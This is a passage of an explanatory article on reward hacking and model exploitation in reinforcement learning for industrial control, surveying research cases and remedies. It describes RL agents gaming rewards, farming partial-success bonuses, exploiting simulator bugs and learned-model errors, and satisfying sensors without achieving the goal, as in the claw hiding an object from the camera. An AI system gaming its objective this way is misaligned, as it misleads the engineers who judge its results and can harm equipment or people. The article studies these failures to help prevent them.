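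Laidlaw and colleagues checked this in simulations that included insulin dosing for people with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward prioritised reducing the cost of insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. The two correlated under the base policy, which had a true score of −72,600. Training on the proxy alone lowered the true score to −599,000. With an added penalty for departing from the states and actions that were usual under the base policy, the true score was −47,600, better than the base policy's. Such a penalty discourages any unusual behaviour, so it could also suppress a useful exotic solution.

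### Why an omitted quantity goes to an extreme

Hackability allows for small errors, but the zero-chiller policy gave up cooling entirely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why maximisation tends to produce such extreme results. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a minimum value. The reward includes only some of these attributes.

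If the agent reaches a final state, every attribute that the reward doesn't mention must be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward does mention. This would raise the reward, so the state would not be final.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so if each is 5, the overall value is 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, the agent does best by raising those two to about 7.1 each and reducing the others to zero. This raises the stated reward from 10 to about 14.1 but lowers the overall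 value from 20 to about 14.1.

A flawed reward may appear to work at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that their system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, so giving up a little of both for revenue is initially worthwhile. As the agent keeps making this trade, the overall value rises, levels off and then falls.

The argument applies only when the omitted attribute competes with the rewarded ones. Optimising a chiller controller, for example, does not affect the colour of the building. An omitted attribute may also be acceptable at its minimum, as when the TCV agent, with no reward for the plasma's shape, made the plasma rounder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm becomes arbitrarily large only under further conditions. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far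 enough. In a plant, physics limits the harm, but the limit may be far beyond what the equipment or the occupants can tolerate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to have the agent hold every unmentioned attribute at its current value, so that any gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. But this requires the agent to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is to keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. They prove that this produces steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often people check on it. The TCV team did something like this by hand when it added a reward for similar ohmic currents after the agent had loaded the structure.

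### Bonuses for progress

Adding rewards can also cause problems. An agent rewarded only for completing a long task may never complete it through random trials, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because part of every circle led towards the goal.

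*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards it adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together give (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can go back and forth forever and collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

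Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that prevents this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 3 and a step back loses 3. Going back and forth now earns only the two step costs.

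The general proof adds up the discounted bonuses over T steps. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

as *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) sets out. The starting potential Φ(s₀) does not depend on what the agent does. The final term disappears if the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonuses therefore change every policy's total by the same amount and leave the ranking alone. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses. The guarantee applies to the total.

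Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change except rescaling the reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs to know more about the environment. For example, an engineer might give a chiller agent a bonus of 5 whenever the water temperature returns to its permitted range. The agent could then collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the water warm up and cooling it again. A potential-based version would take back the 5 (apart from discounting) each time the temperature left the range.

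Potential-based bonuses preserve the best policy of the original reward, even if that policy is to run no chillers. They also don't guarantee that the agent will learn that policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes an agent halfway to a goal in a grid that contains lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because the lava ends the run and the potential then jumps to zero. The bonuses add up to the same total over a whole run either way, but the agent has to learn that from experience.

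An ordinary bonus for progress towards a goal can keep the agent from ever reaching it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task in which the agent passes through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the goal gives a true reward of 100, the wait is about 100 steps and each step in the intermediate state gives a true reward of −1, going for the goal earns roughly 1 per step on average. But if the designer rewards the intermediate state with 5 per step because it leads to the goal, the agent maximises the stated reward by staying there forever. Its true average is then −1 per step, the lowest possible in this task.

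Rewards per step also affect whether the agent learns to prolong a run or end it early. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs. Repeated penalties can favour shorter ones. In the tasks of Chervonyi and colleagues, breaking a hard limit ends the run, which deters the agent because every further step would have earned a positive reward. If the reward had been the negative of energy use, as in the live cooling trials, breaking the limit would have spared the agent further negative rewards. The TCV team avoided this problem by giving a large negative reward when a run ended early.

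### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), studied how people who know RL write reward functions. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with RL experience design rewards this way. Most were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher.

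Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

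A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the real aim. The best policy produced the right behaviour for 83 percent of the rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

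The main cause was that participants rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 0.3 for being only hungry. The ranking is sensible, but an agent adds up its rewards, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. 83 percent of participants rated situations in this way, and only about 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of those who did warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for it. That reward function worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

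Trial and error also fitted rewards too closely to particular algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier written a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the two resulting rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). An engineer who changes the discount factor of a working controller may therefore need to test its reward again.

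The study covers a single toy problem, and its participants were mostly students working under time pressure. Plant engineers have more time and know their equipment better, but they rarely start with a correct measure of success, and they have to assign values to many more than four situations.

### Is the designer at fault?

A natural objection is that the mistake was made by whoever wrote the reward formula, since the agent maximised the formula it received. On this view, "reward hacking" is a misleading name for a specification error, and the solution is to write better specifications.

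The objection is right about responsibility. An RL agent has access to the intended objective only through what people build into its training. The study by Booth and colleagues partly supports the objection, since the participants had a correct reward and most of them spoiled it with unnecessary additions. Teaching them how rewards accumulate would probably have prevented many of those errors.

But better specifications can solve only part of the problem. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that when the agent has many policies to choose from, almost any reward that doesn't rank all of them correctly is hackable. Careful work can reduce the errors, as a penalty of 1.5 per start did for the chiller, but only a complete specification is certain to remove them. The engineers in the live cooling trials found that the people who run a plant can't supply one.

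Blaming the designer doesn't help to find the error in advance. A reward that counts only energy is harmless as a monthly score for an operator who would never cycle a chiller 20 times a day, but it becomes dangerous when an agent without the operator's habits maximises it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers can prevent reward hacking only by limiting the policies available to the agent, limiting how hard it optimises, or giving up on maximising rewards. They recommend using a learned reward to produce a candidate policy in a safe setting, then having people validate that policy before they deploy it.

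## How do agents exploit errors in simulators, models and sensors?

An agent can have the right reward function and still learn an unacceptable policy, because the function's inputs can be wrong. During training, these inputs usually come from a simulator, a model fitted to data, or sensors. If an error in one of these sources makes a bad policy look good, training tends to find that policy. Researchers call this model exploitation when the error is in a model of the environment. Choosing the highest of many imperfect estimates is enough to cause it, so the agent doesn't have to be especially capable.

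### Why the best-looking policy is overrated

Suppose that 100 policies are equally good and a simulator adds to each one's score an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most scores are roughly right, but the highest is on average 2.5 too high, because it belongs to the policy with the largest positive error. This average rises to 3.9 with 10,000 policies and 4.9 with a million.

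Policies differ in quality, so picking the top scorer still helps. If true quality and the errors in the scores both have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 100 policies scores about 3.5 above average, and half of that comes from better quality. If the errors are three times as large, it scores 7.9 above average, but only 0.8 of that comes from better quality.

A simulator's errors are also larger for some policies than for others. Suppose it is accurate for 90 ordinary policies (error 0.1) and poor for 10 unusual ones (error 3), and all 100 are equally good. The top scorer is then one of the unusual ten more than 99 percent of the time. The search favours policies that the simulator scores too highly, which is a good reason to be suspicious of exotic solutions found in simulation.

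RL training compares far more than 100 policies, but they are not independent draws. Similar policies share errors, which weakens the effect. However, training also moves step by step towards policies that score higher, so it can reach large errors that random draws would almost never hit.

### How accurate does a model have to be?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies Skalse and colleagues' test for hackable rewards to two models of the environment with the same reward function. A simulator and the real plant are exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the simulator but a lower value in the plant. When the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every simulator in which the policies aren't ranked as they are in the plant is exploitable, unless all policies have the same value in the simulator or all have the same value in the plant.

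Limiting the agent to a short list of approved policies partly solves the problem for rewards but helps less with models. The paper shows by counterexample that a simplified, safe model may not exist for such a list.

It does offer a guarantee against large mistakes. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probability for any set of outcomes, over all states and actions. The model and the plant cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

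H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε at 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with a δ of 0.01 is then safe for 11 steps, or 55 minutes at one action every five minutes. The decision to stop a chiller in the live cooling trials required looking two hours ahead, which would need a δ of about 0.002. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends the horizon only about tenfold.

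These conditions are hard to meet because δ depends on the worst state and action, not the average. A deterministic simulator that puts the water in the wrong temperature band for even one state and action has a δ of 1, which allows just two steps. In practice, a low average prediction error therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to optimise against. The theorem also covers only finite sets of states and actions.

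An agent that plans beyond the safe horizon can exploit its model's errors, but doesn't always. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model, acts, and plans again. On a simulated task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, its predicted returns were close to its actual returns across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning helped, and caution that their models of other tasks may be less accurate.

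### Bugs and missing physics

People who build simulators leave out what they consider unimportant and make mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), in which two teams of agents played among movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, so the reward matched the aim of the game. At first the playing area had no edge, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely.

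After the researchers enclosed the area, the seekers learned to jump onto a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle forced it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

In another case, agents exploited software around the simulator. Samvelyan and colleagues (2019) trained agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Rewards rose, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought quite competently. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. An industrial plant with a backup controller could have the same flaw if the agent kept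 collecting reward while the backup was in charge.

Errors in plant simulators may be much less obvious than the one behind box surfing, where anyone watching the agent can see that something is wrong. For example, a typing mistake might make a simulated pump use no power below a certain speed. An agent would run the pump just below that speed, and the result would look like a plausible energy saving. Learned-region avoidance, as used on TCV, can't help until somebody notices the error.

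### Learned models outside their data

Instead of programming a simulator, engineers can train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what the environment will do next. A world model takes little compute to run, but its predictions are reliable only for situations similar to its training data. *RENEW* (2026) calls agents' exploitation of the model's errors the central vulnerability of this approach.

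The best-known example comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom where the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and used them to train a network to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model. They adjusted the controller's 1,088 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which is not strictly RL but likewise maximises a total score.

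In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, a controller trained inside a learned model of a game found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. These movements don't have the same effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They had also given the controller access to the model's internal memory, which made the model easier to manipulate.

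The model predicted a range of possible next frames and picked one at random. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the choice was. The table shows how long controllers trained at different temperatures survived on average, in the model and in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
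| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better in the real game than a player pressing buttons at random, who survives for 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, so the controller had nothing to learn. Raising the temperature made the model more random. Tricks became harder to find and the controller had to learn to dodge, but at too high a temperature the model became too difficult to learn in. Ranking the five controllers by their scores in the model gives almost the reverse of their order in the real game. Only testing in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best temperature.

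The same problem appears in recent robotics. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy learned inside a video model based on 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot, and it exploited errors in this model. In one case, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

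The researchers tried to correct the model by running these exploits on the real robot, recording what happened and retraining the model on the recordings. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data. The researchers also had people explore the model with a virtual-reality headset to find where it behaved wrongly. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. A robot hand that closes on empty air does little damage, but deliberately running an exploit on a chemical reactor could be dangerous.

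Industrial researchers are working on similar corrections for digital twins, models that engineers keep updating with data from a particular physical system. *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) addresses the manufacture of biological drugs, where the process is only partly understood and data are scarce. Its method searches for a policy and calibrates the twin at the same time, using the policy's performance to decide which data to collect. The researchers tested it in numerical experiments.

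*Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) treats the digital twin's predicted reward as a rough trend and learns a correction from rewards measured on the physical system. A policy that scores well only in the twin should lose its advantage once it has run on the physical system.

Another approach is to have the model predict only what the controls can affect and take the rest from recorded data. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), a paper on heating and cooling in buildings, uses this approach and warns that a learned model is more prone to bias if it also has to predict weather and price forecasts. This seems sensible, because a model that has learned an accidental link between the controls and the weather could reward an agent for actions that it wrongly predicts will improve the weather.

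### Overestimates from plant logs

An agent can also learn directly from a plant's logs without a model of how the plant works. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on. Many algorithms move this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the logged reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The selection effect enters through the maximum. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 too high. If fresh errors of this size arise at every later step, the excess adds up to 1.54/(1 − γ), or about 15 with γ at 0.9.

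An agent learning on the plant would try an overrated action, receive less reward than predicted and correct its estimate. An agent learning only from logs can't do this for actions that the old controller never took. If the logs contain no hot afternoon with only one chiller running, the agent has to guess the value of running one chiller then, and choosing the action with the highest estimated value favors guesses that are too high.

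More logs from the same controller don't help. In the live cooling trials, the engineers had about ten times as much data from the old controller as from the agent. Networks trained on the combined data did not learn how some of the pumps affected energy use, so the engineers eventually trained on the agent's data alone. They also made the agent penalise actions on which an ensemble of networks disagreed.

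### Measurements that can be satisfied without the result

Rewards and limits on a real plant depend on sensors, and a policy can produce good sensor readings without achieving what the sensors are supposed to measure. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot claw that was supposed to grasp objects. People judged its success from video taken from a single angle, and the agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved the problem.

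In a more ambiguous case from the cooling trials, the temperature sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave exactly 45°F in the pipe. The engineers counted this as an improvement, which was correct if the pipe sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the same policy would have exceeded the limit by 2°F while the sensor still showed 45°F.

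*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a physical experiment to find an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, in this case at 25 kilohertz. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but this circuit had to work without one. The search used an evolutionary algorithm rather than RL. The algorithm wired ten transistors together through programmable switches, scored each real circuit, and bred new circuits from the best ones.

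For frequencies above 60 hertz the score was

a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k a constant. The formula rewards strength, steadiness and closeness to the target. Layzell had first tried rewarding only oscillation, but random circuits almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise.

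Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory rather than oscillating, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The scoring equipment measured the output for only two milliseconds, about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to pass.

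The score rewarded amplified noise, and the short measurement window made a signal from outside the circuit look stable. The experiment used no simulator, so a more accurate one could not have helped. Even circuits that did oscillate sometimes depended on their surroundings. One kind stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope used to examine them was connected.

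### What a test on the real plant reveals

Real-world tests quickly expose model errors that affect something people measure. A robot fails to pick up a box if its strategy relies on the box teleporting into its hand, and an agent that ignores fireballs soon dies in the real game of Doom. Engineers can detect overestimates of reward learned from logs by comparing the predicted reward with the measured one. But many controllers never undergo such a test. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11 percent of the reviewed studies of RL for building control had tested a controller in a real building.

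A test covers only the conditions in which it is run. Tests in a mild spring provide little evidence of how a system will perform in a heatwave, and Layzell's circuits would have passed any number of tests in the room where they evolved. Testing in different surroundings, with different instruments or in another season is more informative than repeating the same test.

Slow damage is harder to detect. If a policy halves the life of a chiller that should last 20 years, a three-month trial will probably show only the energy savings. Engineers have to measure something that predicts the damage, such as the number of starts or the load on a support. On TCV, the controller that strained the machine kept the plasma stable, so it would have passed a test of stability alone.

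The test can also miss a sensor's bias if it relies on that sensor. Detecting the error requires independent evidence, such as readings from a second thermometer or complaints from people in the building.

Plant tests also introduce selection bias. If engineers try 20 equally good policies on the plant and keep the one with the best result, that result will on average be 1.9 standard deviations too high. Retesting that policy and counting only the new data removes this bias.

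Testing software in its real environment may reveal no discrepancy with training. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* points out that physical systems respond slowly and differ from their simulators, which blocks some of the most extreme exploits. In a purely digital task, the agent can train in the same environment where it later works, so an exploit that succeeds in training keeps working after deployment.

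## What unwanted solutions have been found elsewhere in industry?

The evidence for the published cases from industry varies a lot in strength. The strongest comes from running systems, where the agent's choices affected real equipment or customers and somebody measured the result. Evidence from industrial simulators is weaker because nothing real was at stake, although researchers can record exactly what the agent did. Anecdotes are weaker still because they rely on memory. Riedmiller's story about the coils on TCV is an anecdote, while the figure caption about forces on the machine describes a running system. Some papers also warn about what an agent would do under a different reward, which may be a good argument but isn't evidence that an agent did it.

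There are few running systems to learn from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* looks at field uses outside games, robotics and the training of language models, and concludes that they "are rare, and few have adequate documentation". It counts a system as deployed only if it can establish what the agent controlled, how it reached production, which safeguards it had and how its effects were measured. The live cooling trials meet these criteria, as does a system that assigns drivers to passengers at the ride-hailing company DiDi. A study of share trading does not, because it tested its agent only on historical data. The survey doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL because no public primary source identifies the type of controller. In building control, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites a review by Vázquez-Canteli and Nagy,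 which also found that only a small fraction of studies had used a physical system.

Reports of failures are even harder to find than reports of deployments. Dharna and colleagues write that accounts of surprising behaviour are "seldom formally documented" and mostly circulate informally among researchers. Sixteen of their 26 anecdotes are previously undocumented first-hand accounts from the scientists involved. Their reward-hacking cases come mainly from games and laboratories. A company that catches a bad policy before launch has little reason to publish it, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how often the problem occurs.

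### Advertising, recommendations and video

Advertisers on Alibaba's shopping search bid against each other for space. Zhao and colleagues (2018), whose work the survey describes, gave advertisers RL agents that adjusted a bidding formula once an hour. Each agent was rewarded for the value of purchases from its own advertiser's ads, so it could gain by taking a sale from another advertiser without increasing the total value of purchases. The researchers then added the total across all advertisers to every agent's reward.

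The table shows the results of live tests, as changes from the platform's usual keyword bidding.

| Agents and advertisers | Purchase value per unit of cost | Share of clicks leading to a purchase | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only, 10 advertisers with different keywords | +35.0% | +23.1% | −5.2% |
| Own reward only, 1,000 competing advertisers | +6.3% | +3.1% | −3.4% |
| Own and shared reward, 1,000 competing advertisers | +13.0% | +12.6% | −0.7% |

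The gap between 6 and 13 percent is a better measure of the harm from competition than the drop from 35 to 6 percent, because both figures come from the test with 1,000 advertisers, while the drop compares two tests with different advertisers. The survey attributes the gap to independent agents bidding up each other's costs, but the figures don't clearly support this. Agents with only their own reward paid less per click than those with the shared reward, and did worse because fewer of their clicks led to purchases. Perhaps the shared reward left more of the advertising space to the advertisers most likely to make a sale.

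At YouTube, Chen and colleagues (2019) used RL to nominate videos, from a catalogue of about a million, for another program to rank. The agent's main measure of success was the time people spent watching. It learned from the logs of earlier recommenders, which had shown some videos far more often than others. To correct for this, the engineers weighted each logged choice by

π(a | s) / β(a | s),

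where π is the probability that the new policy would choose video a for a viewer in state s, and β is the probability that the old system would. If the old system chose a video once in 1,000 times and the new policy would choose it once in ten, that example counts 100 times.

With such weights, one viewer who happened to enjoy a rarely shown video can outweigh many ordinary examples, so the engineers capped the weights at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, watch time in a live test fell by 0.52 percent, so they kept the lower cap. This small real-world failure resembles the overestimates from plant logs.

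Without weighting, the agent tended to keep recommending whatever the old system had shown most. Adding the weighting nearly tripled the number of nominations from outside the historically top ranks but had no significant effect on watch time, so a company that tracked only watch time would have missed the change. The survey also notes that the published account reports no explicit safeguards for safety, quality or diversity. The published tests would not have revealed whether an agent had raised watch time with videos that people later regretted watching.

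Mandhane and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to decide how coarsely to compress each frame of a video. They rewarded it for the quality of the finished video, subject to a limit on bitrate, the amount of data per second. The agent could easily gain quality by exceeding the limit. A fixed penalty for doing so was hard to tune because the right penalty differed between videos.

The researchers instead had the agent compete against its own past results on the same video, comparing first how far it exceeded the limit and then the quality. This agent exceeded the limit on 20 percent of test videos, compared with 64 percent for the standard encoder. A second version, which was also rewarded for saving bits, exceeded it on 16 percent.

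The reward measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on how much each pixel differs from the original. The table gives the change in bitrate, compared with the standard encoder, at equal quality according to different measures.

| Quality measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, used in training | −4.72% | −6.28% |
| SSIM, which compares local structure | −3.68% | −5.11% |
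| VMAF, which predicts viewers' ratings | −0.53% | −1.88% |

Both agents improved on the standard encoder by every measure, but most of the saving disappeared under VMAF, the measure closest to what viewers see. For the second agent, the saving measured by PSNR was more than three times the saving measured by VMAF. DeepMind and YouTube later reported an average bitrate reduction of 4 percent on a portion of live traffic.

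These problems are less dramatic than a boat circling in a lagoon, partly because companies give the agent little to control. At Meta, engineers trained large neural networks to improve an existing bidding rule, but deployed only new values for the rule's roughly two dozen parameters. An agent rewarded only for people's responses to notifications could learn to send far too many, but Facebook's engineers limited the volume from the start. Their system can subtract reward for every notification sent, and a PID controller adjusts the threshold for sending to keep the overall rate close to that of the old system.

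### A safety test that rewarded near misses

The clearest published case of reward hacking in an industrial simulator is in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023), which looked for safety flaws in a mobile robot that carries parts in car manufacturing. The robot's controller predicts where people will walk and steers around them. As a backup, a laser scanner stops the robot when something enters a zone around it.

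In this test the agent was the simulated worker, and the robot was part of its environment. The agent chose a turning rate and a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres per second. Its goal was to cause a collision that was the robot's fault, so walking into a stationary robot didn't count. Each run ended when there was a collision, when the robot reached its destination, or after 30 seconds.

Random walking seldom causes an informative collision, so the researchers added smaller rewards for danger. At each step the agent received

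- 100 to 200 for a collision, with more for higher speeds
- e^(−d) if the robot was moving at a distance d from the worker
- 0 otherwise.

The agent frequently learned to collect the smaller reward for near misses. It walked in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, stepped out of the scanner's zone so that the robot started again, and repeated this until time ran out. If the distance d is in metres, a worker half a metre from the moving robot earns about 0.61 per step. It takes 165 such steps to match the lowest reward for a collision, but near misses are much easier to learn because the scanner is there to prevent collisions.

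Huck and colleagues noticed the problem because it sometimes stalled their simulations. They first ended any run in which the worker spent a long time in the scanner's zone without a collision. This reduced the farming but did not stop it. They then gave the agent a single reward at the end of each run, equal to the highest risk score from any step, so repeated near misses earned no more than the closest one.

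The researchers found no reward hacking with the new reward. Average computing time fell by 19 to 61 percent, depending on the scenario. The new version found more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, while the old one did in 19.

The hack happened in simulation, so it put nobody in direct danger, but it could have caused harm indirectly. Engineers who saw few collisions might have concluded that the robot was safe, when the agent had stopped looking for collisions. The search also found the kind of exploit its designers wanted. In one scenario, the agent caused a collision by exploiting a gap between the scanner's fields, which exposed a flaw in the robot.

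Dharna and colleagues describe the same pattern in StarCraft II. Samvelyan's team rewarded its agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The agents left enemies with regenerating shields alive, waited for the shields to recover and damaged them again. In both cases, agents could collect the reward for partial success repeatedly as long as they didn't fully succeed.

Huck and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, in which an agent forces a run to end early to collect a final reward. They describe this as a general risk and don't report seeing it in their experiments.

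### Cooling valves in a hotel

Building control has a hazard much like the zero-chiller policy. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that decides every five minutes how far to open a hotel's chilled-water valves. Its reward function penalizes discomfort, energy use above a target, and moving or opening a valve. The designers set the bonus for using less energy than the target to zero because otherwise "a closed valve earns reward while comfort collapses".

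The discomfort penalty reaches its maximum of 1 when the temperature is 2°C from its target, and the reward multiplies it by 0.4, so discomfort can never lower the reward by more than 0.4 per step. If closing the valve earned an energy bonus larger than that, the agent would gain by closing it, however hot the room became. Ali and colleagues give this risk as a reason for their design and don't describe an agent that exploited it.

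A related problem did appear in simulation. In one experiment, units spent between 11 and 51 percent of the time more than 2°C from their target. Beyond that point, a room 6°C too warm scores the same as one 3°C too warm, so the agent gains nothing from a partial improvement.

The simulator had a more basic flaw. Ali and colleagues had built it to look up similar past situations in the hotel's logs. The existing controller opens valves when rooms are hot, so open valves and hot rooms often appear together in the logs. A model that copies this pattern can wrongly predict that opening a valve will make a room hotter. On 26 of 45 units, the simulator also predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the original data. An agent trained on those units could have learned to open valves to reduce its simulated energy use.

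The team caught this with separate tests that compared the simulator's responses with the data. They first added a correction that forced energy use to move in the right direction. Later, they abandoned the simulator and trained the agent directly on recorded operating data.

No hotel guest has felt the effects of either version. Since September 2026, a fixed version of the agent has run "in shadow" on 104 units, meaning it calculates valve positions that are not applied. On one type of unit it had not trained on, it tends to switch between the two extremes. Engineers can already see this in the logs, but they can't yet judge its energy use because a meter needs repair.

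### The Industrial Benchmark

Researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich created a simulator to give others access to the difficulties of industrial control. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, based it on their experience with gas and wind turbines, though it doesn't model any particular machine. The agent adjusts three controls called velocity, gain and shift, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward is

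r = −c − 3f,

where c is consumption and f is fatigue, or wear. There is also a setpoint, which the agent can observe but not change.

Gu objects that the default reward "only incentivizes cost-savings" and encourages inaction. In Gu's version of the task, the agent should move the velocity from 50 to a setpoint of 70 and keep it there, but the default reward doesn't measure how far the velocity is from the setpoint. Gu reports no training run with the default reward, so the objection is based on the formula rather than on an observed hack.

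The published equations allow a rough check. Without calibration effects, delays and noise, consumption depends on the setpoint p, velocity v and gain g through

exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g) / 100).

Basic fatigue is 30,000 / (5v + 100) − 0.01g², or zero if that is negative. In the reward, it is multiplied by a factor that I take to be between 1 and 3, depending on hidden conditions. The table shows the resulting costs with the setpoint at 70.

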